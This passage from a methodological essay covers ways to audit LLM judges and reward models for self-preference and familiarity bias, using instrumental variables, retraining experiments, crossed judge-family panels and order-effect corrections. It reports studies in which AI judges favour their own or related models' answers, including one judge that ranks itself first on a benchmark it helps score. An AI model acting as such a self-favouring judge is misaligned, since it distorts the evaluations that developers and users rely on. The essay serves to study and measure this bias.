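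Wang and colleagues' results allow another test, because they repeated the estimation with rewrites made at temperatures from 0 to 0.6. They found that γ̂ changed by less than 20% and took this as a sign of robustness. Multiplying γ̂ by the change in perplexity recovers the score gain from rewriting. For BERT on SCIDOCS, the gain is 2.29 × 0.41 = 0.94 at temperature 0 and 2.46 × 0.38 = 0.93 at temperature 0.6. Rewriting reduced perplexity by 0.03 less at the higher temperature. If γ were about −2.3, the gain should have been 0.07 smaller, but it was only about 0.004 smaller, and rounding in the published figures could explain at most 0.03 of the discrepancy. RoBERTa's figures show the same pattern.

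Most of the gain therefore doesn't seem to depend on exactly how predictable the rewrite is. This could mean that rewriting helps for some reason other than predictability. Alternatively, perplexity may matter when comparing human text with machine text but make little difference among texts that are already predictable.

### Other candidate instruments

An auditor of LLM judges could look for an instrument that changes less about the text than a full rewrite does. Sampling temperature is easy to randomise and reliably affects perplexity when the range is wide. But the stories generated at high temperature lost coherence, so temperature can affect the score through coherence as well as through perplexity. Keeping the temperature low reduces this risk, but then perplexity barely changes, as the SCIDOCS figures show.

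A random seed, the number that fixes a model's random choices, is independent of topic and quality by construction, but its relevance is weak. Seed 17 may produce a predictable answer to one question and an unusual answer to the next, so knowing the seed doesn't help predict perplexity. Giving every combination of question and seed its own indicator variable wouldn't solve this. The first regression would then predict each text's perplexity perfectly, so P̂ would equal P, and the second regression would be an ordinary regression of score on perplexity, with all its confounding.

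Randomly choosing which model rewrites an answer is more promising, because both versions then have corrected spelling and a machine style. In van Nuenen's study, GPT-5.4's rewrites were more predictable than Gemini's by 0.21 in log-perplexity. But rewriters also differ in skill, and if GPT-5.4's versions scored 0.1 higher because they were better organised, the estimated effect of log-perplexity on score would be off by −0.1 / 0.21, or −0.48.

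Three or more rewriters make it possible to check whether rewriting affects scores only through perplexity. If it does, and the effect is linear in log-perplexity, plotting each rewriter's average score against its average log-perplexity should give a straight line. A rewriter far from the line indicates that it also affects scores in some other way. The check fails if rewriters that make text more predictable also make it proportionally clearer, because the points would still fall on a line.

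Exclusion is most plausible for small swaps that preserve meaning, such as replacing "do not" with "don't" or a word with a close synonym. The auditor can prepare two versions of each answer, use the judge's token probabilities to confirm which is more predictable, and then randomise which one the judge sees. Discarding answers where the swap shifts predictability in the wrong direction guarantees monotonicity. Mahbub and Feng's human raters saw no loss of quality from two synonym swaps, which gives exclusion some support.

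Perplexity averages over the whole text, so twenty word swaps that each add 2 nats raise the log-perplexity of a 300-token answer by only 0.13. If the score difference between versions has a standard deviation of 0.5, testing 100 answers in both versions gives γ̂ a standard error of 0.38. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 5,600 answers. The small change in perplexity also magnifies bias. If the unusual words sound slightly awkward and lower the score by 0.05 for that reason, the estimate moves by another −0.38. Even a perfect estimate would apply only to familiar wording, not to familiar arguments or structure.

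Each of these instruments alters the text. Randomising what an evaluator sees in training would change familiarity while leaving the text alone.

### Actual features as instruments for perceived ones

Imai and Nakamura (2026), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, use an instrument for a different purpose, to study how features of a text affect its readers. In their example, voters rate biographies of political candidates from 0 to 100, and one feature is military experience. Readers may disagree about what counts as a military background, and those who notice it may differ from other readers in ways that also affect their ratings. Comparing the two groups' ratings would therefore be misleading.

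They use the feature's actual presence as an instrument for its perceived presence. Suppose that mentioning military service raises the average rating by 3 points and raises the share of readers who perceive a military background from 10% to 70%. The estimated effect of perceiving a military background is then 3 / 0.6 = 5 points. This estimate applies to readers who perceive the feature only when it is present.

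Biographies that mention military service may differ in other ways, so Imai and Nakamura also adjust for the rest of the text. They have an open-weight language model write or repeat each biography, then train a network to reduce the model's internal representation to a smaller summary that predicts readers' responses. Adjusting for the full representation would fail, as it does with detailed embeddings, because the representation already determines whether the biography mentions military service.

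The adjustment requires that someone could change the feature without changing anything else that matters. Changing "he" to "she" in "He is a doctor" meets this condition if the other relevant feature is the person's profession. Changing "Mrs. Park" to "Mr. Park" in "Mrs. Park loves her children" fails it if pronouns matter separately, because "her" must also become "his". In simulations of the main method with weak confounding, 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect 94% of the time when the condition held and never when it failed.

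The monotonicity assumption is reasonable here, since mentioning military service is unlikely to make a reader less aware of it. The exclusion assumption is more doubtful because, as Imai and Nakamura concede, a feature may influence readers who don't consciously notice it.

An auditor could adapt the design by using actual authorship as an instrument for whether a judge recognises its own answer. The exclusion restriction would then require authorship to affect the score only through recognition. This is unlikely, because Mistral-Small responded to the two synonyms even though it hardly ever recognised its own answers. Authorship could also affect the score through quality, since the judge's answers may be better or worse than the others.

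### Weak instruments

When an instrument has little effect on the suspected cause, the ratio's denominator is close to zero, so small errors can change the ratio a lot. The usual diagnostic is the first-stage F statistic. With one instrument, F is the squared ratio of the instrument's estimated effect on the cause to that estimate's standard error. *Weak Instrumental Variables* (2021) explains that a common rule is to take an F below 10 as a warning that two-stage estimates are biased and their confidence intervals unreliable.

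*Valid t-ratio Inference for IV* (Lee, McCrary and colleagues, 2020) shows that a threshold of 10 for the first-stage F-statistic is too low. F must exceed 104.7 for a test at the 5% level to have a true error rate of 5% with the usual cut-off of 1.96 standard errors. An analyst who keeps the threshold of 10 needs a cut-off of 3.43 standard errors. The paper also re-examines results from 57 papers in the *American Economic Review*. At least half of the results that had passed the usual tests were no longer significant under either rule.

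For the fish market, the averages and standard deviations imply an F of about 20, which meets the old rule but not the new one. Rewriting should be a stronger instrument in a large collection. With 128 pairs, as in the correction method, a fall of 0.4 in log-perplexity and a standard deviation of 0.5 within each group would give an F of about 41 if the analyst ignored the pairing. Comparing each document with its own rewrite would usually raise F considerably.

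Lee and colleagues recommend the Anderson–Rubin test, which remains valid however weak the instrument is. To test a proposed value γ₀, the analyst computes S − γ₀P for every text and checks whether its average differs between originals and rewrites. If it does, the analyst rejects γ₀. The values that are not rejected form a confidence interval. A failure of exclusion would still shift the whole interval away from the true value.

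### Which texts the estimate describes

An instrument shows the effect of a cause only in cases where the instrument changes that cause. *Labour by Design* explains that the draft lottery reveals the effect of service on men who served because of their number, not on men who would have volunteered anyway. Economists call an effect limited to such cases a local average treatment effect. *Bridging Methodologies* (2024) traces the term and the monotonicity condition to a 1994 article by Imbens and Angrist.

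When rewriting is the instrument, the estimate depends most on texts that become much more predictable, such as documents full of errors or unusual phrasing. Polished originals that hardly change contribute almost nothing. The estimate also varies with the rewriter and the collection. BERT's was −9.32 on DL19 and −1.69 on TREC-COVID, so neither figure would be a reliable estimate for a third collection.

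Swanson and Hernán (2014), in *Think Globally, Act Globally*, object that a local effect is often not the one researchers want, and that monotonicity is implausible in many common settings. The first objection is serious for an audit of self-preference, because the auditor usually wants to compare a judge's answers with another model's, and both are already fairly predictable. An effect estimated by comparing human and machine text may be much larger than the effect of the smaller differences between two models.

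### When the biasing attribute is unknown

An auditor can't use an instrument to identify the effect of an attribute without naming the attribute. The instrumental-variable estimate is a ratio whose denominator requires measuring the attribute, and the exclusion restriction is the assumption that the instrument affects the score only through that attribute. An auditor who randomises rewriting can still measure the total change in score without naming an attribute, but that total combines all the effects of rewriting, including that of any real improvement in quality.

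Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, search for a candidate by looking for the feature of a text with the largest effect on an outcome, among features that are neither nearly always present nor nearly always absent. Their running example is a university that wants to know which features of a course description raise enrolment. The user first separates content, such as the subject, from style, and the search covers only style. The method doesn't use an instrument, and it assumes that the recorded background information captures all the confounders, which an instrument would not require.

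An auditor who applies the search to a judge's scores might find that answers with an opening disclaimer gain the most. The search could equally find that clear answers do, and the scores alone wouldn't show which preference is a bias and which is good judgment. The method always returns a strongest feature, even from noise, so the auditor should test the result on new answers. After naming the feature, the auditor can add or remove it directly and may not need an instrument.

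## Keeping the text fixed and changing the evaluator's training

Rewriting an answer to make it more familiar can also make it better. An auditor can avoid this problem by leaving the answer unchanged and comparing evaluators with different training. The answer's quality is the same whichever evaluator scores it, so quality alone can't explain why the scores differ.

To see what remains, write evaluator e's score for text y as

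S_e(y) = m_e + βQ(y) + αF_e(y),

where m_e is the evaluator's general leniency and F_e(y) is how familiar the text is to that evaluator. If two evaluators have the same β and α, their scores differ by

S₁(y) − S₂(y) = m₁ − m₂ + α[F₁(y) − F₂(y)].

Subtracting the difference between the evaluators' scores for a second text, z, also removes leniency. If evaluator 1 scores y at 7.5 and z at 7.0, while evaluator 2 scores them at 6.2 and 6.1, the evaluators differ by 1.3 on y and 0.9 on z. The remaining 0.4 reflects familiarity.

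As in the earlier comparison of two judges, familiarity that both evaluators share cancels out, and the result is wrong if one evaluator responds to quality more strongly than the other.

### Reward models and their base models

Developers usually build a reward model by taking an existing language model, the base model, and training it further on human or machine preferences. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models favour text written by their own base model. Reward models based on Tulu, Llama and Qwen each scored eight models' answers to 977 prompts. Reward models use different scales, so the researchers converted the scores for each prompt into ranks.

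Each group of reward models ranked answers from its own base model, or from that model's family, slightly higher than the other groups did. The answers differed in quality, but every group ranked the same ones.

The preference data also had an effect. Reward models trained on Tulu's preference data favoured Tulu's answers more than reward models trained on the Skywork dataset did. Tulu's data included answers written by an earlier Tulu model, which may have made that style familiar. The lean towards the base model remained when Malik and colleagues separated the reward models by training data.

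Differences in skill could explain part of the lean. After training on both datasets, the best reward model based on Qwen 2.5 7B chose the correct answer to 71.6% of the benchmark's mathematics problems. The best ones based on three 8-billion-parameter Tulu models scored between 57.9% and 62.8%. If Qwen's answers to mathematics problems were more often correct, a Qwen-based reward model could be right to rank them higher. But the 977 prompts came from general chat, so mathematics is unlikely to account for the whole result.

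Training also worked better when the reward model came from the same line as the model being trained. A Tulu model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before reinforcement learning. It reached about 60 with reward models from its own line, but only 54.5 to 56.4 with reward models based on Llama 3.1 Instruct, although these scored higher on benchmarks. A reward model's bias towards its own family therefore doesn't necessarily make it worse for training that family.

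Reward models that share a base often share a developer and training data too. To isolate the effect of the base, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained Llama and Gemma reward models on the same preferences with the same settings. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based model ranked words about individual achievement and freedom higher, while the Gemma-based model ranked words about relationships higher.

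The gap was widest early in training on 77,000 preferences, narrowed over roughly the first third, then stayed about the same. With a different dataset, it took around 100,000 preferences to remove most of the gap between Llama and Gemma, but Qwen-based models still differed from both after that much training.

The base models already differed in the same way before any reward training. The researchers ranked 85,517 tokens by how much more likely Llama was than Gemma to give each one as the answer, with extra weight on tokens that at least one model was likely to use. "Freedom" came first and "Love" came second from last.

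This is good evidence that a reward model's scores depend on what its base model learned. It is weaker evidence that reward models score familiar text higher. A model may assign "freedom" a high probability as an answer because it has learned to treat freedom as a great thing, and that learned judgment would then explain both the probability and the reward.

### Likelihood relative to a panel

An auditor can look for a similar pattern in full answers by measuring how predictable each one is to a particular language model compared with other models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, first compute the log-likelihood per byte under model m,

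s_m(y | x) = Σ log P_m(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / bytes(y).

Dividing by bytes makes models with different tokens comparable. They then subtract the median for the other models in a panel:

Δs_m(x, y) = s_m(y | x) − median of s_p(y | x) over all p ≠ m.

If an answer averages −0.50 nats per byte under Qwen and the median of the other models is −0.58, then Δs is 0.08. The subtraction removes predictability common to the whole panel, so a plain sentence that every model predicts well gets a value near zero.

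Fein and colleagues took 4,800 answers that 24 models gave to 2,400 prompts, and computed the rank correlation between reward and Δs for each combination of ten language models and five reward models. The average absolute correlation was 0.08 to 0.12, depending on the reward model, but some individual correlations were much larger. The table shows the results for four of the ten language models.

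| Reward model | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, based on Llama-3.1-8B | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Skywork, based on Qwen3-8B | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Skywork, based on Qwen3-0.6B | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| Allen Institute, based on Llama-3.1-8B | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.06 | −0.01 |
| OpenAssistant, based on DeBERTa | 0.18 | −0.01 | 0.13 | 0.04 |

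All five reward models gave higher rewards to answers that were relatively likely under Qwen2.5-7B, although none of them is based on it. Shared training data could have made Qwen2.5-7B's style familiar to all five. But those answers may be better, in which case an unbiased reward model would show the same correlation.

Comparing reward models helps to separate these explanations. The first two Skywork models in the table were trained with the same pipeline but from different base models. If each favoured its base model's style, the Llama-based one should have a higher correlation than the other in the Llama-3.1-8B column and a lower one in the Qwen3-8B column, but its correlation is 0.02 higher in both. The Skywork model based on Qwen3-0.6B even has a slightly negative correlation with its own base.

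These results are compatible with those of Malik and colleagues, who looked at answers actually written by the base models or related models. They suggest that the correlations found by Fein and colleagues come mostly from something the reward models share. Topic is one possibility, because the correlations pool answers to different prompts. If Qwen2.5-7B is unusually good at predicting mathematical text, and mathematical answers tend to get high rewards, the correlation will be positive even if style has no effect. Comparing the two answers to each prompt would remove this problem.

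### Frequent words

Some text is familiar to every language model because it is common in the language. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, tested whether ten reward models score more frequent English words higher. They asked for the "best", "greatest" or "worst" thing ever in one word, and regressed each word's reward on its log frequency.

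Positive words are more common in English and also make better answers to "What is the best thing ever?", so sentiment is a confounder. The researchers therefore repeated the regression, controlling for each word's emotional value. The table shows how many of the ten reward models had a significantly positive slope.

| Question asks for | No control | Sentiment controlled |
|---|---|---|
| The best thing | 10 | 2 |
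| The greatest thing | 8 | 5 |
| The worst thing | 7 | 8 |

Sentiment seems to account for most of the apparent preference for frequent words as answers to "best", because frequent words tend to be positive. Positive words are poor answers to "worst", so leaving out sentiment there hides part of the effect of frequency.

Christian and colleagues compare the remaining effect to the mere-exposure effect in people, who tend to like things more after seeing them repeatedly. However, a dictionary of emotional values is a crude control for how good an answer is. Frequent words could also be better answers because readers are more likely to understand them. Comparing reward models can't separate these two explanations, because a frequent English word is familiar to all of them.

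### Training the judge or the writer

The comparisons so far use evaluators with different base models, but researchers can also change a single evaluator by training it further. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own news summaries. Versions that were better at recognising their summaries also preferred them more strongly. As a control, the researchers also fine-tuned the models on unrelated properties, such as a summary's length or number of vowels.

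Because the summaries stayed the same, a change in their quality can't explain the result. But besides making the summaries more familiar, the training taught the judge to pick out its own text from a pair of summaries, and it may have kept doing so when asked which summary was better. The control tasks don't rule this out, because none of them rewarded the judge for choosing its own text.

Ordinary training also changes judges. Nik Khah and Bahreini used models from successive training stages of two families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, to compare pairs of stories. Within each family, every stage judged the same 200 pairs, all written by the other family. They measured how much a judge's probability of choosing a story as "better" changed for each additional nat of surprise per token.

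For OLMo-2, this slope went from −0.057 in the base model to −0.069 after all the training. For an average pair, whose stories differ by 0.40 nats, that is a shift of about half a percentage point towards the more predictable story. The data are compatible with a shift of up to 2.7 points on an average pair and about 5 on the pairs that differ most. Zephyr's slope moved the other way, from +0.024 to +0.076.

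These slopes concern α, the judge's general preference for predictable text. They don't show whether training makes a judge favour the style it was trained on, because no judge read stories written by models in its own family.

A third approach trains the writer to resemble the judge. *Preference Leakage* (2025) studies what happens when a language model generates training data for a smaller "student" model and then judges the student's answers. In most comparisons between two students, judges strongly favoured the one trained on data that the judge had generated. One exception was a pair of Mistral copies, one trained on data from GPT-4o and the other on data from Llama 3.3.

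A better teacher may produce a better student, so both teachers should judge the same outputs. If GPT-4o's student wins 60% of the time with GPT-4o as judge and 45% with Llama 3.3 as judge, the student's overall quality doesn't explain the 15-point gap. The gap could still reflect a difference between the two judges' standards, which the students have learned from them.

*Preference Leakage* also found more bias towards smaller student models. It suggests that small models mainly pick up features that recur throughout the data, such as formatting. That would fit a preference for familiar style, because large models usually memorise particular answers more easily than small ones do.

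### Assigning training texts at random

An experiment could isolate the effect of exposure by randomly choosing which texts an evaluator is trained on. The auditor collects two answers to each question and randomly assigns one to half A and the other to half B. The auditor then trains two identical copies of the evaluator further, one on each half, with the same settings and number of steps. This training uses only text prediction, with no scores or preferences. Afterwards, both copies score every answer.

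Let S_A and S_B be the scores from the two copies. The estimated effect of exposure is

D = ½ [average of (S_A − S_B) over half A + average of (S_B − S_A) over half B].

Suppose the copy trained on half A gives half A an average score of 7.3 and half B 7.0, while the copy trained on half B gives them 7.0 and 7.1. Half A scores 0.3 higher with the copy trained on it than with the other copy, and half B scores 0.1 higher, so D, the average of the two differences, is 0.2. Each difference compares two scores for the same answers. If one copy is more lenient overall, it raises one difference and lowers the other by the same amount, which leaves D unchanged.

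Random assignment also protects against a general change in skill. If the copies respond to quality with different strengths β_A and β_B, this adds

½ (β_A − β_B)(Q̄_A − Q̄_B),

where Q̄ is the average quality of a half. The coin tosses make the two averages similar in a large sample, so this term should be close to zero.

*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) estimates how much a single exposure changes predictability by inserting documents into the training of OLMo 2 and keeping a partner for each one out. Across 4,832 pairs, seeing a document once raised its log-probability by 0.0221 nats per token relative to its partner, which lowers perplexity by about 2%. The inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs. The study measured predictability, not quality scores, so an auditor would have to collect those as well.

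Such a small change makes the effect on scores hard to detect. If each nat of familiarity raises a score by 0.5, one exposure raises it by about 0.011. If the difference between the copies' scores for an answer has a standard deviation of 0.3, measuring D with a standard error of 0.005 takes 3,600 answers. Repeating the texts in training would enlarge the change, but it would also make memorisation more likely. The auditor should also repeat the whole experiment with new random splits, because training can make two copies differ by chance.

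Dividing D by the change in log-probability would give an effect per nat. This would use exposure as an instrumental variable, which requires that exposure affect the score only through familiarity.

If the evaluator is a reward model, the auditor can train two copies of its base model on the different halves, then give both the same preference training. The amount of preference training should match the amount normally used, because the gap between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models shrank as training went on.

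### Content, skill and memory

Training on a text can teach an evaluator facts as well as wording. If an answer in half A correctly warns that grapefruit interacts with a drug, the copy trained on A may score that answer higher because it has learned that the interaction is real. If the warning is false, the same training could teach the copy the error. In both cases D is positive, even if familiar wording has no effect.

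The auditor can reduce this problem by putting one answer to each question in each half, so that both copies see every question. This matters because *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) found that nearly all fine-tuned judges were less accurate on questions they had not seen in training than on questions they had, even when all the answers were new. The auditor can also include questions with an answer key to check whether exposure makes a copy more accurate or only raises the scores it gives.

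Extra training can also damage an evaluator. When Nik Khah and Bahreini asked which of two stories was "more creative", both base models usually preferred an intact story to the same words in random order. After fine-tuning on example answers, Zephyr chose the scrambled version 87% of the time, though the fine-tuned model chose the intact story 88% of the time when asked which was "better". Before interpreting D, an auditor should run such a check on both copies, using the exact question from the audit.

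Splitting individual answers at random can put the same writers' work in both halves, which makes both copies familiar with those writers' styles. Any preference for a familiar style then raises both copies' scores and cancels out of D, which mainly measures the effect of having seen particular texts. An evaluator could strongly favour familiar style and still have a D of zero.

To study style, the auditor has to expose the copies to different styles and test them on new texts.

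| What the copies see | What they score | What the difference reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Different answers by the same writers | Those answers | Memory of particular texts, including their facts |
| Answers by different writers | New answers by all the writers | The writers' style, habits and typical content |
| The same answers in different styles | New answers in each style | Style, including any skill at reading it |

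In the second design, the auditor assigns whole writers at random, so ten writers count as ten observations, no matter how many answers each contributes. The third design needs a rewriter, but flaws in the rewriting do less harm than usual because both copies of the evaluator score the same rewritten texts, and any loss of clarity affects both.

Checking whether a copy can recite its training texts is not enough to separate memory from style. In *SeenRef*, Jung and An (2026) trained small add-ons to a language model, each on up to eight comments by one author, to imitate that author. Another model then scored how similar the imitations were to a reference text by the same author. Scores were higher when the reference was one of the training texts, even after adjusting for how the author's own comment scored against the same reference.

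This inflation was about the same whether add-ons reproduced a long passage from their training texts in 95.5% of cases or only 1.7%. With 32 training texts, add-ons reproduced passages in 96.2% of cases, but Jung and An detected no inflation. Their experiment trained the writer but not the evaluator, so it can't show how exposure affects an evaluator. It does show that exposure can affect scores without much verbatim recall, so the test texts need to be new.

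Even a clean result shows only how extra exposure changes a copy of the evaluator, not how much past exposure has shaped the original's scores. If the evaluator was already trained on thousands of texts in a style, another hundred may change little, and D could be close to zero even though the evaluator strongly favours that style. Starting from an earlier training checkpoint could reveal a larger effect, but only if that checkpoint can already judge texts.

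## Having every judge family rate every model family

An auditor who can't retrain an evaluator can still use the differences between existing ones, by having judges from several model families rate answers from all of those families. Awuni and colleagues did this with four open-weight model families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5.

For each of 194 prompts, every judge compared the answers from each pair of model families in both orders. Four families make six pairs, so with two orders and four judges there were 9,312 judgments. No judge saw its own answers, so the study concerns family preference, not self-preference. A win counted as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, averaged over the two orders. A judge that reversed its choice when the order changed therefore gave each answer 0.5.

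### Rows and columns

Put the average scores in a grid with a row for each judge and a column for each family of answers. Let P(j, c) be the average support that judge j gives family c, and write it as

P(j, c) = μ + a_j + b_c + γ_jc.

Here μ is the overall mean, a_j is judge j's general generosity, and b_c is how well family c's answers do with the judges on average. The interaction γ_jc is any further support that judge j gives family c. By definition, the b terms add up to zero, as do the γ terms in each row and column. Every comparison divides one point between two answers, so each row averages 0.5. Therefore μ = 0.5 and every a_j = 0.

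The obvious way to look for bias in family f's judge is to stay in its row and compare its support for its own family with its average support for the other three. Its own-family cell is 0.5 + b_f + γ_ff. The four cells in the row add up to 2, so the other three average 0.5 − (b_f + γ_ff)/3. The difference is

row contrast = (4/3)(b_f + γ_ff).

This includes b_f, so a family that writes good answers makes its judge look biased. Awuni and colleagues instead stay in family f's column and compare judges. The γ terms in the column add up to zero, so the other three judges' cells average 0.5 + b_f − γ_ff/3. Subtracting this from the own-family cell gives

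column contrast = (4/3) γ_ff.

The quality term cancels because all four judges rated the same answers.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Average support from the other judges | Row contrast | Column contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.160 | 0.076 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.056 | 0.034 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.057 | 0.084 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | −0.004 | 0.076 |

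Qwen and Yi have the same interaction, 0.057, but b is 0.063 for Qwen and −0.060 for Yi. Their own-family cells are therefore 0.5 + 0.063 + 0.057 = 0.620 and 0.5 − 0.060 + 0.057 = 0.497. Comparing cells within each row makes Qwen look strongly biased and Yi look unbiased, while comparing cells within each column gives both the same lift, 0.076. The row contrasts had a correlation of 0.95 with the Bradley–Terry strengths of the families' answers. The correlation for the column contrasts was −0.24, which means little with only four families.

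The global lift, the average of the four column contrasts, is 0.067 (95% interval 0.053 to 0.084). On average, a family's answers received 6.7 percentage points more support from their own judge than from the others. The row contrasts have the same average because the b terms sum to zero, so confusing the two contrasts gives wrong results for individual families but not for the panel average.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* shows the same difference with eight models ranking one another's medical answers. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, while Qwen 3.5 122B ranked its own above only 30.2%. Yet both placed their own answers higher than outside judges did by similar amounts, 0.97 and 0.73 positions respectively.

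### When judges give scores

A judge that gives scores can be generous or severe to everyone, and the column contrast now includes this tendency, a_j. Subtracting the same contrast for answers the judge has no tie to removes it. *CompanionBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI companions, did this for GPT-5.1. On Chinese conversations, GPT-5.1 scored models from its own developer 0.016 points higher than the other judges did, and neutral models 0.263 points lower. Its preference was therefore 0.016 + 0.263 = 0.279 points, rather than the 0.016 that the uncorrected contrast gives.

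The neutral models came from families with no judge on the panel. This avoids a smaller problem in the column contrast, where the other judges may favour their own families. Suppose only the Qwen judge is biased, and it scores Qwen's answers 0.09 too high and every other family's 0.03 too low. It is one of the three outside judges of Yi's answers, so their average score is 0.01 too low and the unbiased Yi judge appears to favour Yi by 0.01.

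A biased judge can change which model ranks first. In *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of scientific tasks scored by three judges, GPT-5.6 Sol leads Claude Opus 5 by 0.42 points out of 10. GPT-5.6 Sol is also one of the judges, and each of the other two ranks Claude first.

### What the human check can test

Awuni and colleagues also had three researchers compare 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. They excluded one researcher, whose verdicts hardly matched the others'. The remaining two agreed on 266 pairs, or 66.5%. Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.482. The panel of judges matched the agreed verdicts 57.1% of the time, compared with 42.1% for always guessing the most common verdict.

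Awuni and colleagues then used these pairs in a logistic regression to predict a judge's support from whether the judge and the answer came from the same family. The same-family coefficient was 0.370, and adding the human verdict to the regression changed it to 0.382. They take this as independent evidence that quality doesn't explain the effect.

However, the design nearly guarantees this result. When the Qwen and Yi judges compare a Qwen answer with a Yi answer, one judge is from the same family as the answer people prefer, and the other is from the same family as the answer they reject. The human verdict is therefore uncorrelated with family ties, however accurate or noisy it is. In a linear regression, adding the human verdict would not change the same-family coefficient. In a logistic regression, adding an uncorrelated variable that helps predict the outcome usually makes the other coefficients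 slightly larger, as happened here.

The weak agreement between the two researchers therefore does little harm, but the check adds little evidence. The crossed design itself rules out a simple difference in quality. A more informative check would allow some judges to respond more strongly than others to the human verdict.

### Familiarity and the 61% fall

Answers from a judge's own family were much more predictable to it, with an average log-probability of −0.69 per token (perplexity 2), against −1.38 (perplexity 4) for other families' answers. Unlike the human verdict, this measure differs between judges reading the same answer, so it can account for some of the same-family effect. Adding it to a regression with other controls reduced the same-family coefficient by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. For two otherwise evenly matched answers, the estimated chance that a judge chooses the related one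 falls from 57% to 53%.

Awuni and colleagues give reasons not to treat this fall as the effect of familiarity. Adding variables to a logistic regression changes the scale of its coefficients, so the fall isn't a share of a fixed total. A common cause could also make an answer both more predictable to the judge and more highly scored. For example, suppose a developer trains its models to end answers with a summary, and the same training leads its judge to score answers with summaries higher. The judge will find those endings predictable and reward them, but making an answer without a summary equally predictable wouldn't raise its score.

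The remaining coefficient of 0.116 could still be due to familiarity, because the likelihood measure covers only the first 400 characters of each answer and, like perplexity, would barely detect a familiar plan or argument.

### How order effects hide a preference

Across the panel, judges picked a different winner in 55.4% of pairs when the order changed. The rate was 42.1% for Qwen and 78.8% for Gemma. A judge that has a stable preference but makes random mistakes, picking its preferred answer with probability p each time, reverses with probability 2p(1 − p), which can't exceed 50%. Gemma must therefore have been responding to position. A judge that ignores content and picks the first answer with probability q reverses with probability q² + (1 − q)², so Gemma's rate corresponds to a q of about 0.88.

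Giving both answers 0.5 after a reversal keeps this habit from looking like favouritism, but it also discards any real preference on that pair. *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that takes the first option 80% of the time and otherwise chooses a model-written text 90% of the time. Overall, it chooses the model-written text 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 58% of the time. Gemma's support for its own family, 0.543, may be diluted in a similar way. If 78.8% of those pairs contributed 0.5 each, the rest must have averaged about 0.70.

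Using only the pairs without a reversal raises the global lift from 0.067 to 0.211. Awuni and colleagues don't treat this as a corrected estimate, because the restriction selects pairs by their outcome and gives Qwen's judge more weight than Gemma's.

Presentation order can even reverse the sign of a result. Żatuchin found that position decided 72% of Llama 3.1 70B's choices about its own product descriptions, far more than in the comparison cells. In the raw figures, Llama seemed to disfavour its own descriptions by 19.5 points, but among choices that didn't depend on order, it favoured them by 1.9 points.

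### Judges of unequal accuracy

Like the DBG score, the column contrast assumes that all judges are equally sensitive to quality. A judge that chooses at random gives every family a score of 0.5, which is more than a weak family gets from accurate judges. An unusually accurate judge gives a strong family a higher score than other judges do. If weak models judge poorly and strong models judge well, both will seem to favour their own families even if neither does.

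The medical rankings contain a possible example. Outside judges placed Qwen 3.5 122B's answers at about 6.6 out of 8 on average. Random ranking would place them at 4.5, so a moderately inaccurate judge could produce Qwen's apparent bias of 0.73 positions. Inaccuracy can't explain GPT-5.6 Sol's result. Outside judges placed Sol's answers at about 4.7, close enough to the middle that accurate and inaccurate judges should give them similar average ranks, but Sol placed them at about 1.7.

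For the four-family panel, a rough calculation suggests that differences in accuracy explain little of the 0.067 lift. Suppose each judge's response to quality is proportional to its share of pairs without a reversal. Differences in accuracy would then create a lift of about 0.025 for Qwen, 0.014 for Gemma and almost none for Llama and Yi. The average is about 0.01, which leaves most of the lift unexplained.

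Accuracy mattered more for the story selections in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. After the researchers adjusted for severity and quality, self-preference averaged 0.181 points out of 7. It fell to 0.003 when they excluded two judges that gave nearly everything one of two adjacent scores.

### Four families are a small sample

The interval of 0.053 to 0.084 reflects variation between prompts, so it applies only to these four model families. Shuffling verdicts within prompts gave a p-value of 0.0002, but shuffling the family labels gave 0.038. Four judges can be matched with four families in only 24 ways, so the second test could not have given a much lower value. Leaving out the Qwen judge reduces the global lift to 0.037.

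Adding model families would help more than adding prompts. Żatuchin calculates that a study with five models and 3,000 trials per cell would have an 85% chance of detecting a five-point preference for a model's own text. With ten models and 200 trials per cell, the chance would be 92%.

### Using human scores as the reference

A regression can compare each judge with people instead of with other judges. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had nine models answer 596 prompts and score all 5,364 answers. Three trained people also scored each answer. Apart from an adjustment for the criterion being scored, their model is

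judge's score = δ_j + β_j · (human score) + s_j · [own answer] + λ · [answer by a relative] + noise.

Each bracket is 1 if the description applies and 0 otherwise. The coefficient δ_j is the judge's generosity, s_j its self-preference and λ its family preference. The method allows for unequal accuracy because β_j differs between judges. For example, if β_j is 0.8 and s_j is 0.25, a judge gives 0.40 to another model's answer that people scored 0.5, but 0.65 to an equally good answer of its own.

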